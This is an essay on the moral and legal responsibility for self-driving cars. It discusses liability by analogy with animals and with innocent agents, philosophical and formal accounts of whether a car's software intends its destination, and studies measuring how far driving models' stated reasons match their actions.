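An injured cyclist needs someone to pay her hospital bill even if nobody was to blame. In *Sit, Stay, Drive*, Duffy and Hopkins (2013) proposed that the law treat self-driving cars like dogs, since both can act independently and yet are somebody's property. They argued for strict liability, under which the owner has to pay for the harm even if not at fault. They thought this would be fair and would not discourage people from adopting the cars. Köhler's account is compatible with the proposal, since somebody can owe compensation for an accident without deserving blame.

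Other proposals borrow different parts of animal law. Schaerer and colleagues suggested in 2009 that the owner of a semi-autonomous machine should be liable for supervising it negligently, like the owner of a domesticated animal. The robot researcher Kate Darling draws more broadly on the history of animals, and told Science Friday that people have long worked with non-humans that make decisions and learn, including the horses they used for travel. She suggests licences for owners or operators, mandatory training and disclosure of risks, according to Grommé, Odendaal and ten Berge (2023), whose review has the same title as her book, *The New Breed*. Darling compares holding robots accountable for their own failures to 14th-century trials of pigs.

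*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems* (2025) points out that dogs and AI systems are both legally objects, so their owners, makers or users have to answer for the harm they cause. But animal law doesn't settle which of these people should answer for a car, because a carmaker, unlike a dog breeder, can alter what it has already sold by rewriting the software. Strict liability for the owner therefore makes more sense for a fleet company that controls its own cars than for a private buyer who has to accept whatever update the maker sends.

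Strict liability could fall on the maker instead. From December 9, 2026, the EU will apply it to newly released AI products, according to *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026). The usual rationale, given by an American judge in 1944, is that a manufacturer can insure against injuries and spread the cost among the public. In *Rethinking Robot Liability*, Henderson (2026) opposes applying strict liability to every AI harm, which would treat every AI activity like lion taming. An AI-enabled treadmill is much less dangerous than a demolition robot, and Henderson thinks ordinary negligence and product defect law can deal with most cases.

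Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio reject the comparison between robots and animals. They agree that makers and owners should be liable for robots, but only because robots are manufactured products with some degree of unpredictability. They argue that humans create every part of a robot and completely understand its circuits, whereas an owner trains an animal that nature has supplied. They also stress that animals can suffer and robots can't.

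The philosopher John Danaher defends the comparison in Philosophical Disquisitions' *Are robots like animals* (2019). He replies that domesticated animals are partly artificial too, after many generations of selective breeding. He also doubts that anyone understands a robot completely, since large teams build robots from existing parts and some software is opaque even to experts. He adds that knowing how something works doesn't make us responsible for what it does. For example, the scientists who mapped the nervous system of a tiny worm aren't responsible for its behaviour.

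Danaher has a more interesting reply about control. The neuroscientist José Delgado once stopped a charging bull by radio, through electrodes he had implanted in its brain. We could require dog owners to have similar control over their dogs, but we don't, probably because it would be cruel. So the limits on an owner's control over a dog are partly moral. If a car has no interests that we need to respect, we can require an emergency stop in every car without wronging it. This supports Köhler's view that the norms for cars should be stricter, and it suggests that the difference in suffering bears on responsibility after all.

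People often praise a guide dog as well as its trainer. Balogh (2019), in *Probing Networked Agency*, discusses John Sullins's suggestion that the breeder, the trainer, the user and the dog all share the credit, and that something similar might hold for robots. Balogh accepts this for the dog, which has a nature that its trainers didn't give it, but not for the machine, whose behaviour comes entirely from humans. It seems a mistake to conclude that the dog is morally responsible. A wild boar's nature owes even less to humans, yet the boar can't be held responsible for trampling a garden. People who praise a guide dog may only be encouraging it or expressing affection. On machines, Balogh agrees with Köhler that responsibility stays with humans.

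The comparison works less well when the instrument has no owner. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) objects that we cannot make the operator responsible for an autonomous system that may have no human operator. This is a serious problem for a program that keeps running after its creator has vanished, which is a bit like a stray dog. A driverless taxi has no operator behind the wheel, but a company sends it out, and the same company or another made its software. Köhler's norms apply to those who train and sell an instrument as well as to those who use it, so they don't require a human driver.

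### Why a taxi driver is different

A human taxi driver and his passenger have the same pattern of intentions that Köhler attributes to the car and its passenger. The driver intends to drive to an address, and the passenger intends to use the taxi to get home. But the driver, unlike the car, can be held responsible for his driving. If he hits a cyclist because he was looking at his phone, he is to blame and the passenger is not.

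The pattern of intentions therefore doesn't determine who is responsible. We also need to know who can answer for their conduct. The taxi driver can understand the cyclist's complaint and defend what he did or admit he was wrong. Köhler doesn't discuss taxi drivers, but his account is compatible with this difference because he applies it to minimal agents. The comparison only shows that "she used it to get home" doesn't fully explain why a human is responsible. The explanation must also include the fact that the thing she used was not a moral agent.

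Köhler's treatment of Nyholm's bank robbery example fits this too. He thinks the adult is responsible because the adult uses the child as an instrument, even though the child holds the gun. He grants that this case is messier than the car case, because the child has interests that matter morally and goals of its own, which give the adult less control. But the child, like the car, can't take over responsibility from the person who uses it.

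Criminal law has a similar rule for what it calls innocent agents. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, describes an old English case in which a man named Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple. Not knowing it was poisoned, she ate some and gave the rest to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of murder but did not convict his wife. The rule also covers people who use a child under ten to commit a crime. *Criminal Liability in AI-Enabled Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes a model that extends the idea to AI by treating the human who uses or directs the system as the perpetrator and the system as only an instrument.

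Saunders's wife was an adult who could answer for her conduct in general, but she was not responsible for this death because she didn't know about the poison. The same would be true of a taxi driver who unknowingly delivered a poisoned cake. So responsibility requires the ability to answer for one's conduct, but it also depends on what the person knew or should have known, and on what they could control.

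The passenger isn't responsible for a taxi driver's mistakes, partly because she has no control over how he drives. Replacing him with software doesn't give her any control, so she doesn't become responsible just because she is now the only moral agent in the car. In a private car that she has to supervise, she has some control and therefore some responsibility.

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, makes a similar comparison for AI agents that carry out tasks such as booking a flight. The human controls the "what" and the system controls the "how", as when someone hires an independent contractor and a court asks who controlled the means. A ride in a driverless taxi fits this description well. Yao reserves "pure tool" for things that a human controls step by step, like a calculator, so a car can be an instrument in Köhler's sense without being a pure tool in Yao's. The contractor comparison helps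 explain why the passenger is not responsible for the braking, but a driving system, unlike a human contractor, can't answer for bad work, so Yao proposes a standard of care for the developer.

A company, such as a taxi firm, generally can't escape liability by saying that its employee made an autonomous decision. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* suggests applying the same standard to companies that deploy AI. The argument is stronger for a driverless taxi, because the firm has no driver to share the blame. The passenger would still be at fault if she opened her door into the cyclist's path, as she would be in any taxi.

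## Does the car intend to reach the destination?

Köhler interprets the trip as one in which the car intends to drive to an address, although his account of responsibility doesn't require the car to have intentions. Someone who sees the car as a mere tool will say that only people have intentions here. To decide who is right, we need to know what an intention is and what happens inside the car after the passenger taps "home".

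### From "home" to the steering wheel

Autoware, a free software package for self-driving cars, has public documentation that describes how it handles a route. An app first has to turn "home" into a position on a map. Autoware then keeps track of the route, which is always in one of four states: "unset" while the software waits for a request, "set" once it has a route, "changing" while it tries to replace the route, and "arrived" at the end.

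Autoware's *Mission Planner* works out the route as a sequence of lanes on a stored map. In an older version, it ignores pedestrians, other vehicles and road works. The planner keeps the route until it receives a new goal or new checkpoints.

A different component chooses the manoeuvres. Autoware's *Behavior Path Planner* receives the route from start to destination, the positions of other road users, the state of the traffic lights and the map. In the invented trip, this component would decide to change lanes before the turn. *Self-Driving Cars* (2019), a survey of the field, describes a similar component that picks a point about five seconds ahead and the speed the car should have when it gets there. Engineers call this point the "goal", so in their sense the car keeps getting new goals on its way to the same house.

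A motion planner then works out a path to that point that the car can physically follow and the passenger will find comfortable. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) presents these three stages (route, manoeuvre and path) as the conventional way to organise planning. Autoware's *Planning component design* adds a final check. If the path is unsuitable, the software generates another or starts an emergency response.

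If road works close the usual street, another part of the software or a remote assistant has to request a new route, because the route planner doesn't detect road works. ROS Index, a catalogue of robot software, lists a setting that forbids rerouting while the car is driving itself. If the setting allows rerouting, the software accepts a new route only if the change is safe, which depends partly on how many seconds away the car is from the point where the new route begins. If something blocks the destination, Autoware can look for an alternative if the app permits it. Otherwise, only the route changes.

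### Does a stored destination count as an intention?

Christian List and Philip Pettit, whose account Köhler uses, set a fairly low bar. They think an agent needs:

1. states that represent how things are in its environment,
2. states that specify how things should be, and
3. the capacity to process both, so that it steps in when its environment doesn't match what it is after.

The car meets the first condition with its map, its estimate of its own position and its record of nearby objects. The stored destination meets the second. The planners and the controls meet the third, since they keep the car moving until it arrives. On a functionalist theory like this one, a state counts as a belief or a goal because of its causes and effects, even if it is stored as numbers in a computer's memory.

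Köhler admits that the conditions are easy to satisfy. Even a thermostat arguably meets them, because it registers the temperature, has a setting, and turns on the heating when the two differ. The conditions also don't separate intending from wanting, since the passenger's idle wish for ice cream would meet the second condition too. So List and Pettit give good reason to credit the car with a goal, but we need further grounds to call that goal an intention.

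Daniel Dennett requires even less. We take what he calls the intentional stance towards something when we assume that it has the beliefs and desires it ought to have in its situation, and predict that it will act sensibly in light of them. If these predictions work, he counts the thing as an intentional system, "whatever its innards" (quoted in Popa, *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*).

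Dennett's account of intention doesn't require the car to have any particular part. Someone who knows that the car is going home and has information about the closed street can predict, without reading any code, that it will take another street. The intentional stance doesn't help predict the path of a bicycle, which goes wherever its rider steers it. But an engineer could predict the car's detour from the software alone, and critics will say that the car only behaves as if it had an intention. Dennett would reply that behaving this way is all there is to having an intention.

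For Donald Davidson, causes matter as well. In *Machine Intentions*, Berkich (2018) explains that on Davidson's account, someone does one thing with the intention of doing another if she favours the second, believes the first will achieve it, and acts because of this attitude and belief. The attitude and belief must also cause the action in the right way. A man might board a plane marked "London" because he wants to go to England, when the plane is actually bound for London, Ontario. If a hijacker then diverts it to England, the man ends up where he intended to go, but only by accident.

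In the car, the stored destination plays the part of the favourable attitude, and the route plays the part of the belief that the left-hand lane leads there. Together they cause the lane change. If the car had swerved left at the right moment because of a faulty sensor, it would not have changed lanes in order to get home. The car lacks beliefs in Davidson's full sense. He thought that even animals have no beliefs, so he would hardly have attributed them to a car. But anyone who accepts that a dog can believe its bone is under the tree can drop this restriction, and the car then comes close to satisfying the account.

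Elizabeth Anscombe held that an action is intentional if we can ask "Why are you doing that?" in a sense that calls for a reason for acting. The question doesn't apply if the honest answer is "I didn't realise I was". The answers often form a chain. For example, the car moves left to get into the turning lane, gets into that lane to turn at the junction, and turns there to get home. Each answer corresponds to something in the software. The chain also leaves out side effects, such as the delay to the van behind, because no part of the plan is there to cause them.

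In an ordinary driving system, however, an engineer has to give these answers after reading the logs. Anscombe thought that people normally know what they are doing without observing themselves, and the car seems to have no such knowledge. She did allow that a cat stalking a bird has an intention it cannot express, so the car's silence doesn't rule out an intention. But we can't use her question to determine whether the car is enough like the cat to have one.

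Michael Bratman's theory of individual intention, which underlies his account of shared intention, fits the software best. He thinks an intention, unlike a desire, settles what to do. Once the passenger intends to go home, she stops considering whether to go to the cinema instead. Her intention also rules out options that conflict with it and leads her to plan how to get home.

The stored destination plays much the same role. The software doesn't check at every junction whether home is still the best place to go. The route rules out overtaking a slow truck if that would make the car miss its turn, and the software plans a route, manoeuvres and a path to reach the destination. When a street is closed, the software changes the route but keeps the destination.

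The car never chose between home and the cinema, so its destination rules out alternative lanes and streets but no alternative destinations. The planners Bratman describes can also reconsider their goals. The passenger would give up going home if her sister called from the hospital, whereas Autoware looks for another goal only when it cannot reach the one it has. Despite these differences, the car has a state that does most of what an intention does in a human traveller, even though the passenger chose the destination. That seems enough for a modest kind of intention, unless sceptics can show that something essential is missing.

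### Can an artefact act of its own accord?

The philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker argued in 1981 that computers can't act. As Berkich reconstructs her argument, an agent must be able to form intentions, and forming an intention means thinking, with approval, "I shall do this". Only a being with a first-person perspective can think that, and Baker held that machines cannot have one. No description can replace the "I" in that thought. Oedipus, for example, can demand that people find the killer of Laius without realising that he is the killer. Similarly, a computer could hold any amount of information about the car with a certain licence plate without thinking "that's me".

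Berkich replies that this requirement is too demanding even for people. A sabre-toothed tiger might kill a caveman who had to think "I shall climb this tree" before climbing. He only needs to represent, of himself, that climbing will get him away, and a machine could do that without being conscious. A driving system constantly does something like this when it plots its own position on the map and plans from there. Baker later accepted that a dog can work out where to dig for its bone from its own point of view, without any concept of itself.

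Many sceptics also think an artefact can't act of its own accord because its designers have determined what it does. Berkich illustrates this with a toy car that follows notches in a plastic disk, so whoever cuts the notches decides where the toy goes. But if the toy could detect obstacles and cut new notches to get around them, its maker would no longer decide its route.

The Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity were real machines of this sort. Mission control told them where to go, and they built maps, compared possible routes and chose one. Berkich calls this forming intentions "of the crudest sort", and concedes that somebody still has to show that a computer can have beliefs and desires. The self-driving car is much like the rovers, with the passenger in place of mission control.

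A stricter defender of the mere-tool reading could accept all of this and still call talk of goals a convenient shorthand. Some followers of Wittgenstein hold that a machine is only an artefact because we can describe whatever it does in purely causal terms. But there is presumably a causal description of the passenger's brain too, and she still intends to go home. Popa gives another reason to resist this view. A hammer's shape makes it obvious what it does and why, but the causal process inside a system that has learned from data is long and partly unintelligible, so we need to mention goals to explain its behaviour. This shows that talk of goals is useful, though a sceptic could still doubt that it is literally true.

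### Whose goal is it?

Popa is a different kind of sceptic. She accepts that AI systems have a minimal form of agency and can learn and set sub-goals, but she denies that their main goals are their own. Those goals belong to the people who research, design and approve the systems. Her main example is software that monitors a user's mental health and overestimates the risk of self-harm when the information is unclear. To explain this, we need to know how the software works and also that its designers wanted people to seek help.

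This is convincing as an explanation, and it would work equally well for a car that leaves cyclists extra room. But a goal that comes from somebody else can also be one's own. Suppose a courier's boss tells her to take a parcel to a house she has never heard of. She doesn't care about the parcel, but she still intends to deliver it, and if a street is closed, she takes another route.

A sceptic can reply that the courier made the goal her own by agreeing to it. She wants her wages, and she could have refused the job. If we keep asking why she is doing it, we eventually reach something she wants for herself, whereas the same questions about the car lead us to the passenger, who wants to be at home, and the company, which wants the fare. This seems to be what Popa means when she says that only more advanced agents, such as human adults, pursue their own goals.

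The car has no further purpose of its own, but that doesn't show that it has no intention. A retriever brings back birds because people bred it to, yet the dog, not the breeder, is trying to reach the bird. Popa treats animals differently from machines because she explains animals' goals by survival and reproduction, which nobody designed. But human purposes explain much of what a retriever does, and it still has a goal, so it is doubtful that this difference matters.

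The retriever cares whether it succeeds, and the car doesn't seem to. The dog gets frustrated if it can't reach the bird, but if the passenger cancels her trip, the software just waits for another request. If an intention has to matter to whoever has it, the car has none. That would be a serious objection, but it is about feelings, not where goals come from, and none of the five theories requires an agent to care about its goals.

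According to Popa, Deborah Johnson denies only that computers are *moral* agents, though her view is often summed up as the claim that they are moral entities but not agents. Nyholm and Köhler would agree that computers are not moral agents. Johnson was replying to Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, who count something as an agent if it interacts with its environment, operates without outside influence and learns. She objects that this leaves out the people who design computers and the social setting in which they work.

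In later work, Johnson and Mario Verdicchio divide agency between the designers, the users and the AI system. They hold that the humans have intentional agency, while the system has only causal agency. On this view, the car causes the passenger to arrive, but only she and the engineers have intentions.

The lane change is awkward for Johnson and Verdicchio. If only humans have intentions, nobody intended the car to move left just then. The passenger was reading and didn't notice, and the engineers wanted their cars to change lanes when appropriate but didn't have this street and this evening in mind. Johnson and Verdicchio could accept this, since nobody intends the exact moment a washing machine starts to spin either. But a washing machine follows a fixed cycle, whereas the car moved left because its route turned left ahead and there was a gap in the traffic. "It intended to get into the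 turning lane" is a fair description of that, if we don't read too much into it.

On Popa's account, too, the lane change is a sub-goal that the system sets for itself. There is therefore a stronger case that the car intends manoeuvres such as the lane change than that it intends to reach the destination. The same goes for the courier, who receives the address from her boss and picks the streets herself.

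### Driving models that state reasons

The verdicts so far rely on identifiable, separate components. In many recent systems, one neural network handles most of the driving task. Developers train it end to end, so it learns from recorded driving to turn camera images directly into a path, and no separate component chooses the manoeuvres. Some of these models also generate reasons in words. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) presents one that takes in images from several cameras, the car's recent movements and, optionally, navigation instructions. The model then writes a short explanation, for example that the car should move slightly to the right because a stopped truck is blocking the left side of the lane, and produces a path for about the next six seconds.

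An intention to get home is hard to locate in such a model, because the house is usually much more than six seconds away. According to NVIDIA, the newer Alpamayo 2 Super receives its navigation only as language, so it may get an instruction to turn left without any information about the house. The destination presumably stays in ordinary navigation software. So if anything intends to reach the house, it is the car as a whole, not the network that drives it. This fits the theories of intention, which are about agents and not their parts, but it means a better driving model doesn't necessarily bring the car any closer to intending its destination.

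The stated reasons might still be evidence of smaller intentions. NVIDIA also has the model produce labels such as "yield" or "change lanes", which it describes as a compact description of intent. A car that can explain its manoeuvres might pass Anscombe's test, but only if the explanations are connected to how it drives. *Alpamayo-R1* reports that the model planned up to 12 percent better in difficult cases than a version that produced only a path, and that further training made its reasons and actions 37 percent more consistent. But training on explanations could improve a model's driving even if the explanation it gives on a particular occasion has little influence on what it does.

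Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested how much a model's written reason influences its path in four models. After a model wrote its reason, they changed the text and had the model produce a new path from it. They subtracted the effect of merely rewording the reason and compared the result with the effect of blanking out the cameras.

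In Alpamayo 1.5, changing the meaning of the written reason moved the path 14 to 19 percent as much as blanking the cameras did. In two other models, AutoVLA and ORION, the presence of a reason mattered more than its meaning. Deleting the reason or replacing it with filler moved the path about 16 percent as much as blanking the cameras did, while changing its meaning moved the path about 3 percent as much.

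Manalu and colleagues also checked whether the models' paths matched the moves described in their text. When Alpamayo 1.5's text described an upcoming move to the left or right, its path ended on that side in only 71 of 155 cases, which is no better than chance. AutoVLA's path matched its text in 66 of 74 cases from the same set of driving events. Alpamayo's score may be misleadingly low, because a small move to the left on a road that bends right could still end on the right. AutoVLA's text might also have given a direction mainly at proper turns, where a match is easier.

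Anscombe's question calls for an agent that can say what it is doing, and Davidson's account requires the reason to cause the action. Taken at face value, these results show that neither model reliably does both, if its words are supposed to be the reason. AutoVLA usually states the correct direction, but the content of its words hardly affects where it goes. Alpamayo 1.5's words do affect its path, but they are a poor guide to it.

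Other studies have found similar results. In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) trained driving models with and without certain kinds of information. Leaving out the stated reasoning barely changed the planning scores, while leaving out the car's own movements and its navigation goal lowered them a lot. A model that had the movements and the goal, but received no images and produced no reasoning, did as well as or better than a model with everything. It could apparently score well by relying on the car's recent movements.

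A model can also be wrong about what matters in a scene. For example, a self-driving car may be moving because the light ahead is green, while a pedestrian stands by the crossing and another car is parked at the side of the road. The pedestrian would matter if she stepped out, but the parked car doesn't matter at all. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on questions about causes like these. The best model answered 70.6 percent correctly, and four did worse than chance. Models that answered more questions correctly did not produce more accurate paths.

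*Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of such models, offers one explanation. In some designs, the text and the path come from the same visual information, but the path doesn't depend on the text, so the stated reason may be a rationalisation.

The experiments show that a car's explanations are weak evidence about why it did something. And since the explanations are about trucks and pedestrians, even an accurate one would be little evidence of whether the car intends to reach the house. None of this shows that the car has no intentions. People also give reasons that had no influence on them, and we don't conclude that they acted unintentionally.

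A driving model may not state its reasons most of the time. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) describes Alpamayo 2 Edge, a model with two billion parameters, small enough to run in the car. It writes a reason only when one is needed, which saves computing power in routine driving. If the stated reasons were the car's intentions, the car would have no intentions whenever the model wrote no reason. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) reports that a camera-only model with just 68 million parameters did better in simulation than Alpamayo 1 and 1.5. This suggests that driving well, at least in simulation, doesn't require a large model that reasons in words.

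### Which verdicts apply to other AI agents?

List and Pettit's conditions apply to many other AI systems. Köhler uses them for AlphaGo Zero, a program that represents the Go board, aims to win and chooses its moves accordingly. A program that books flights would also meet the conditions, and Dennett's stance would help us predict what it does. Popa's argument applies too, since somebody asked for the flight and somebody else designed the program. As with the courier, this doesn't settle whether the program also has the goal.

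Bratman's theory is more selective. A game program that works out its best move anew each turn has a goal, but it need not have settled on a plan. A booking program that keeps to the chosen dates and tries another airline when the first is full is more like the car. If an advertisement for a cheaper flight led it to book a trip to a different city, we would have reason to doubt that it had settled on a plan. Such a program can probably answer Anscombe's "why?" fluently, but the driving experiments suggest that we should test separately whether its answers influence what it does.

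Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, observes that philosophers usually start from human intentional action, which makes it hard to say anything positive about simpler forms of agency. This has happened to some extent with the car, which always lacks something when compared with its passenger, whether deliberation, self-knowledge or feelings. But the car does much more than a thermostat, because it can give up a route, a lane or a manoeuvre and still pursue the same destination.

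*Agentic Vehicles for Human-Centered Mobility* (Yu, Frank and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a vehicle's autonomy, its capacity to carry out tasks by its own rules, from its agency, which involves interpreting and adapting goals. On the paper's scale from 0 to 4, a car that reroutes around traffic is only at Level 1. At Level 2, it can respond to a request such as "take me to a quiet place". The passenger still supplies the purpose, but the car has to compare possible destinations and settle on one. In Bratman's theory this is part of intending, and on an ordinary trip home the passenger does it herself.

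Yu and colleagues also imagine a passenger who has a heart attack during the trip. A car that only stores her address would presumably keep driving her home. One with more agency would notice that she wasn't responding, work out what was wrong and get help. It would treat the address as an instruction given for a reason, and would stop following it when that reason no longer applied.

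## Can an intention in a driving system be defined and measured?

Several computer scientists have tried to define intention precisely enough for an engineer to check whether a particular system has an intention. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, start from an agent's reasons for choosing one action over another. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would be just as good for the agent, provided it were guaranteed to produce the same outcome.

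For example, Alice waters her plants and they grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she wouldn't water them, so she intends to make them grow. Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He would still start the fire if something else were going to destroy the car, but not if the insurer were going to pay him regardless. So he intends to get the money, and the loss of the car is a side effect.

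### Two routes home

Suppose a self-driving car scores each route by adding 100 points for arriving home and subtracting 1 point for every minute of driving. Route A takes 20 minutes, passes a school and gets the car home, so it scores 100 − 20 = 80. Route B also takes 20 minutes and passes no school, but road works block it just before the house, so the car never arrives and the route scores −20. The car therefore takes route A.

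To check whether the car intends to arrive, we guarantee that it would also arrive by route B. The value of B then rises to 80, which is as good as A, so the car does intend to arrive. If we guarantee only that B passes a school, its value stays at −20 and the car still prefers A, so passing the school is a side effect.

Sometimes no single outcome explains the choice. If route B took 25 minutes, guaranteeing arrival would raise B's value only to 75. Guaranteeing both arrival and a 20-minute trip would raise it to 80, so the car takes route A both to get home and to save five minutes. Ward and colleagues have a similar example in which Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good and to pay less tax, and wouldn't give for any one of these reasons alone. She intends all three results, but not side effects such as the newsletter the charity starts sending her.

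### The formal definition

A policy is a rule that determines what an agent does in each situation. In slightly simplified notation, an agent that follows policy π intentionally causes the outcome of a variable O in a setting e if three conditions hold:

1. O belongs to a set of variables Y. For each variable in Y, W lists the settings in which we guarantee its outcome, and e is one of the settings listed for O.
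2. The reference set REF(π) contains an alternative policy π̂ for which E[U | π] ≤ E[U | π̂, with Y = Y(π) in W].
3. Y and W are as small as possible, so the inequality fails if we leave out any of the variables or settings.

U is utility, the sum of everything that matters to the agent. In the example, it is 100 for arriving minus 1 per minute. E is the expected value, an average weighted by probability. Y(π) stands for the values the variables in Y would have under π. The left side of the inequality is the utility the agent expects from its actual policy. The right side is the utility it would expect from the alternative if the variables in Y turned out as they do under π. REF(π) contains policies the agent could have followed instead. A setting is one way everything outside the agent's control might turn out.

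In the example, π is taking route A, π̂ is taking route B, and O is whether the car arrives. Y contains only O, and the inequality holds because 80 ≤ 80. It would also hold if we guaranteed both arriving and passing a school, but the third condition rules out this pair because guaranteeing arrival is enough.

The settings matter when chance is involved. Suppose that road works block B on half of all evenings, and that the car always takes A because it can't find out in advance whether B is blocked. B is then worth 80 on clear evenings and −20 on the others, which averages 30. Guaranteeing arrival on the evenings with road works is enough to raise that average to 80. By the definition, the car intentionally gets home only on the evenings with road works, since B would have got it there on the others.

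This result comes from comparing A only with B. It sounds wrong because the car seems to be trying to get home every evening. Suppose the alternative is instead to stay parked, which is worth 0. Guaranteeing arrival on half the evenings raises the value of staying parked only to 50, while guaranteeing it on all of them raises it to 100. With this alternative, the car intentionally gets home every evening. The definition gives the reason for choosing one policy over another, and that reason can change with the alternative.

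Ward and colleagues apply the definition to the world as the agent represents it, so a car with an outdated map may intend to get home by a street that has been closed for months. They also prove that an agent can intend only outcomes that its decision causes according to its own model. Means count as intended too. In their example, a robot that has to acquire beans and operate the espresso machine to fetch a coffee intends those steps as well. Likewise, a car that has to move into the turning lane to get home intends that move.

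### Different models, different intentions

Ward and colleagues built on a definition from *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018). The definition first uses much the same test to identify which variables the agent intends to affect. It then defines the intended outcome as the values of those variables that the agent likes best among those it considers possible. So a surgeon whose patient dies during a risky cancer operation intended to affect whether the patient lived, and intended survival, not death.

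The second stage works poorly when the outcome depends partly on luck. Suppose the car chooses a route partly to save time, and the trip takes 20 minutes unless every traffic light happens to be green, in which case it takes 12. By this definition the car intends a 12-minute trip, though "hopes for" would be more accurate. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner make the same point about someone who buys a lottery ticket. Ward and colleagues object that the definition may count an outcome the agent cannot influence as intended, while excluding the one that explains its choice. Their own definition avoids this by counting the outcomes that explain the choice, whether or not they are the best possible ones.

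Both definitions need a reference set, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show that the choice of set can change what an agent is said to intend. In their example, a man chooses a job that impresses his girlfriend over an equally well-paid one that pleases his parents. Compared with having no job, he intends to earn money and impress his girlfriend, but compared with taking the other job, he intends only to impress her.

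The choice of variables also affects which outcomes count as intended. In one version of the trolley problem, somebody pulls a lever to divert a runaway trolley onto a loop of track, where it hits and kills a man and stops before it can kill five others. If the model has separate variables for the hit and the man's death, the person at the lever intends only the hit, because the death isn't needed to stop the trolley. If a single variable covers both, that person intends the death too.

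The school raises the same problem. Suppose route A gets the car home because it runs along School Street. The car then intends to drive along School Street as a means of arriving. Whether it also intends to pass the school depends on whether the model separates the two. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that people may disagree about the right model. For a car, it seems reasonable to start with what the software represents. If the software stores the street but has no record of the school, passing the school can't be one of the car's reasons for taking route A.

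### Side effects in criminal law

Criminal law can count a foreseen side effect as intended. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) adapts legal concepts of intent for software. In a standard legal example, a man puts a bomb on a plane to collect insurance money. He doesn't want the passengers to die, but he knows they almost certainly will if the bomb explodes, so he intends their deaths "obliquely". This holds even if the bomb is unreliable, because the deaths would still follow if his plan worked.

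Ward and colleagues explicitly leave out oblique intent, and the deaths are only a side effect under their definition. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (Ashton, 2021) proposes a way to add it to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's framework. A car that knows about the school and takes route A would obliquely intend to pass it.

Ashton's version of direct intent, the stronger kind, has four requirements. The agent must have had an alternative, be able to observe or infer the result, foresee that its action can cause the result, and aim at it. The result doesn't have to be likely. An assassin who fires from very far away intends to kill the target even if he expects to miss.

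An agent meets the fourth requirement if it wanted the result, or if it had an alternative that it expected to be less likely to cause the result. Taken literally, the second condition makes passing the school a direct intention, since route B would have avoided it. Ashton defends this condition as what courts do when they can't know what someone was thinking. A person who aims a loaded gun at someone and fires can hardly deny having meant harm. But the second condition seems too broad for a car choosing between routes, because every route passes something that another route would have avoided.

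It may be possible to identify what software intends by inspecting its internal calculations. *Definitions of Intent for AI Derived From Common Law* (Ashton, 2020) describes a delivery drone crossing a city of three by three squares, from the bottom left to the top right, with a no-fly zone in the middle. The route straight through has a path cost of 2.8, and the lowest-cost route around has a path cost of 3.4. If the drone's expected cost is 2.8 and it steers into the middle, it directly intends to enter the no-fly zone. If its expected cost is 3.4 and it steers north, but the wind blows it into the middle, it doesn't. An observer on the ground might see the same flight path in both cases.

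### Scoring a collision

After a crash, investigators may have the driving software but no record of what it was trying to achieve. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, therefore compare the car's policy with the best and worst policies it could have followed. They calculate two numbers:

- The scope of agency is the highest probability of a collision under any permitted policy minus the lowest. It measures how much the car could have influenced the result.
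- The intention quotient is the car's own probability of a collision minus the lowest one, divided by the scope of agency. It is 0 if the car did everything possible to avoid the collision and 1 if it did everything possible to cause it.

For example, suppose the safest policy has a 10 percent chance of a collision, the most dangerous has a 90 percent chance and the car's own has a 70 percent chance. The scope of agency is then 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the intention quotient is (0.7 − 0.1) ÷ 0.8 = 0.75. To score a whole sequence of events, Cano Córdoba and colleagues average the values from each moment. For the quotient, they give more weight to moments when the car had more influence.

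They tested the method in a simulation where a car hits a pedestrian who has stepped onto a crosswalk. A parked truck near the crosswalk blocks the car's view, and the road is slippery. The car can brake, accelerate or coast, and its top speed is five metres per second. The comparison leaves out policies that stop the car when no pedestrian is within 15 metres, since a car could avoid every collision by never moving.

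Cano Córdoba and colleagues treat an intention quotient of at least 0.75 as evidence of intention and one of at most 0.25 as evidence against it, provided that the scope of agency is at least 0.5. The car's intention quotient was 0.73, but its scope of agency was only 0.18, too low to draw a conclusion. They then varied how slippery the road was and where, how cautious the pedestrian was, and whether the truck was there. Across 21 scenarios, including the original, the average intention quotient rose to 0.84 and the average scope of agency to 0.50, and they concluded that there was evidence that the car intended to hit the pedestrian.

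They also compared this car with two others that had different driving policies:

| Car | Scenarios | Intention quotient | Scope of agency | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | Evidence of intention |
| Second | 100 | 0.53 | 0.64 | Not enough evidence either way |
| Third | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | Evidence against intention |

The method clearly separates the first car from the third, but a high quotient may have an explanation other than intention. A car that can't detect pedestrians might score as high as one that aims at them, and so might a car that keeps its speed because it gives great weight to saving time. By Ward and colleagues' definition, this last car doesn't intend the collision, because it would have no more reason to brake if it were guaranteed to hit the pedestrian anyway.

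The two routes show the same difficulty. Route A certainly passes the school and route B certainly doesn't, so a car that takes A scores 1 for agency and 1 for intention to pass the school. It gets the same scores for arriving home. Moving the school to the closed route could help tell the two apart, since the car would still take the open one. But a single trip shows only how well the car's behaviour promotes a result, not whether the result explains the behaviour.

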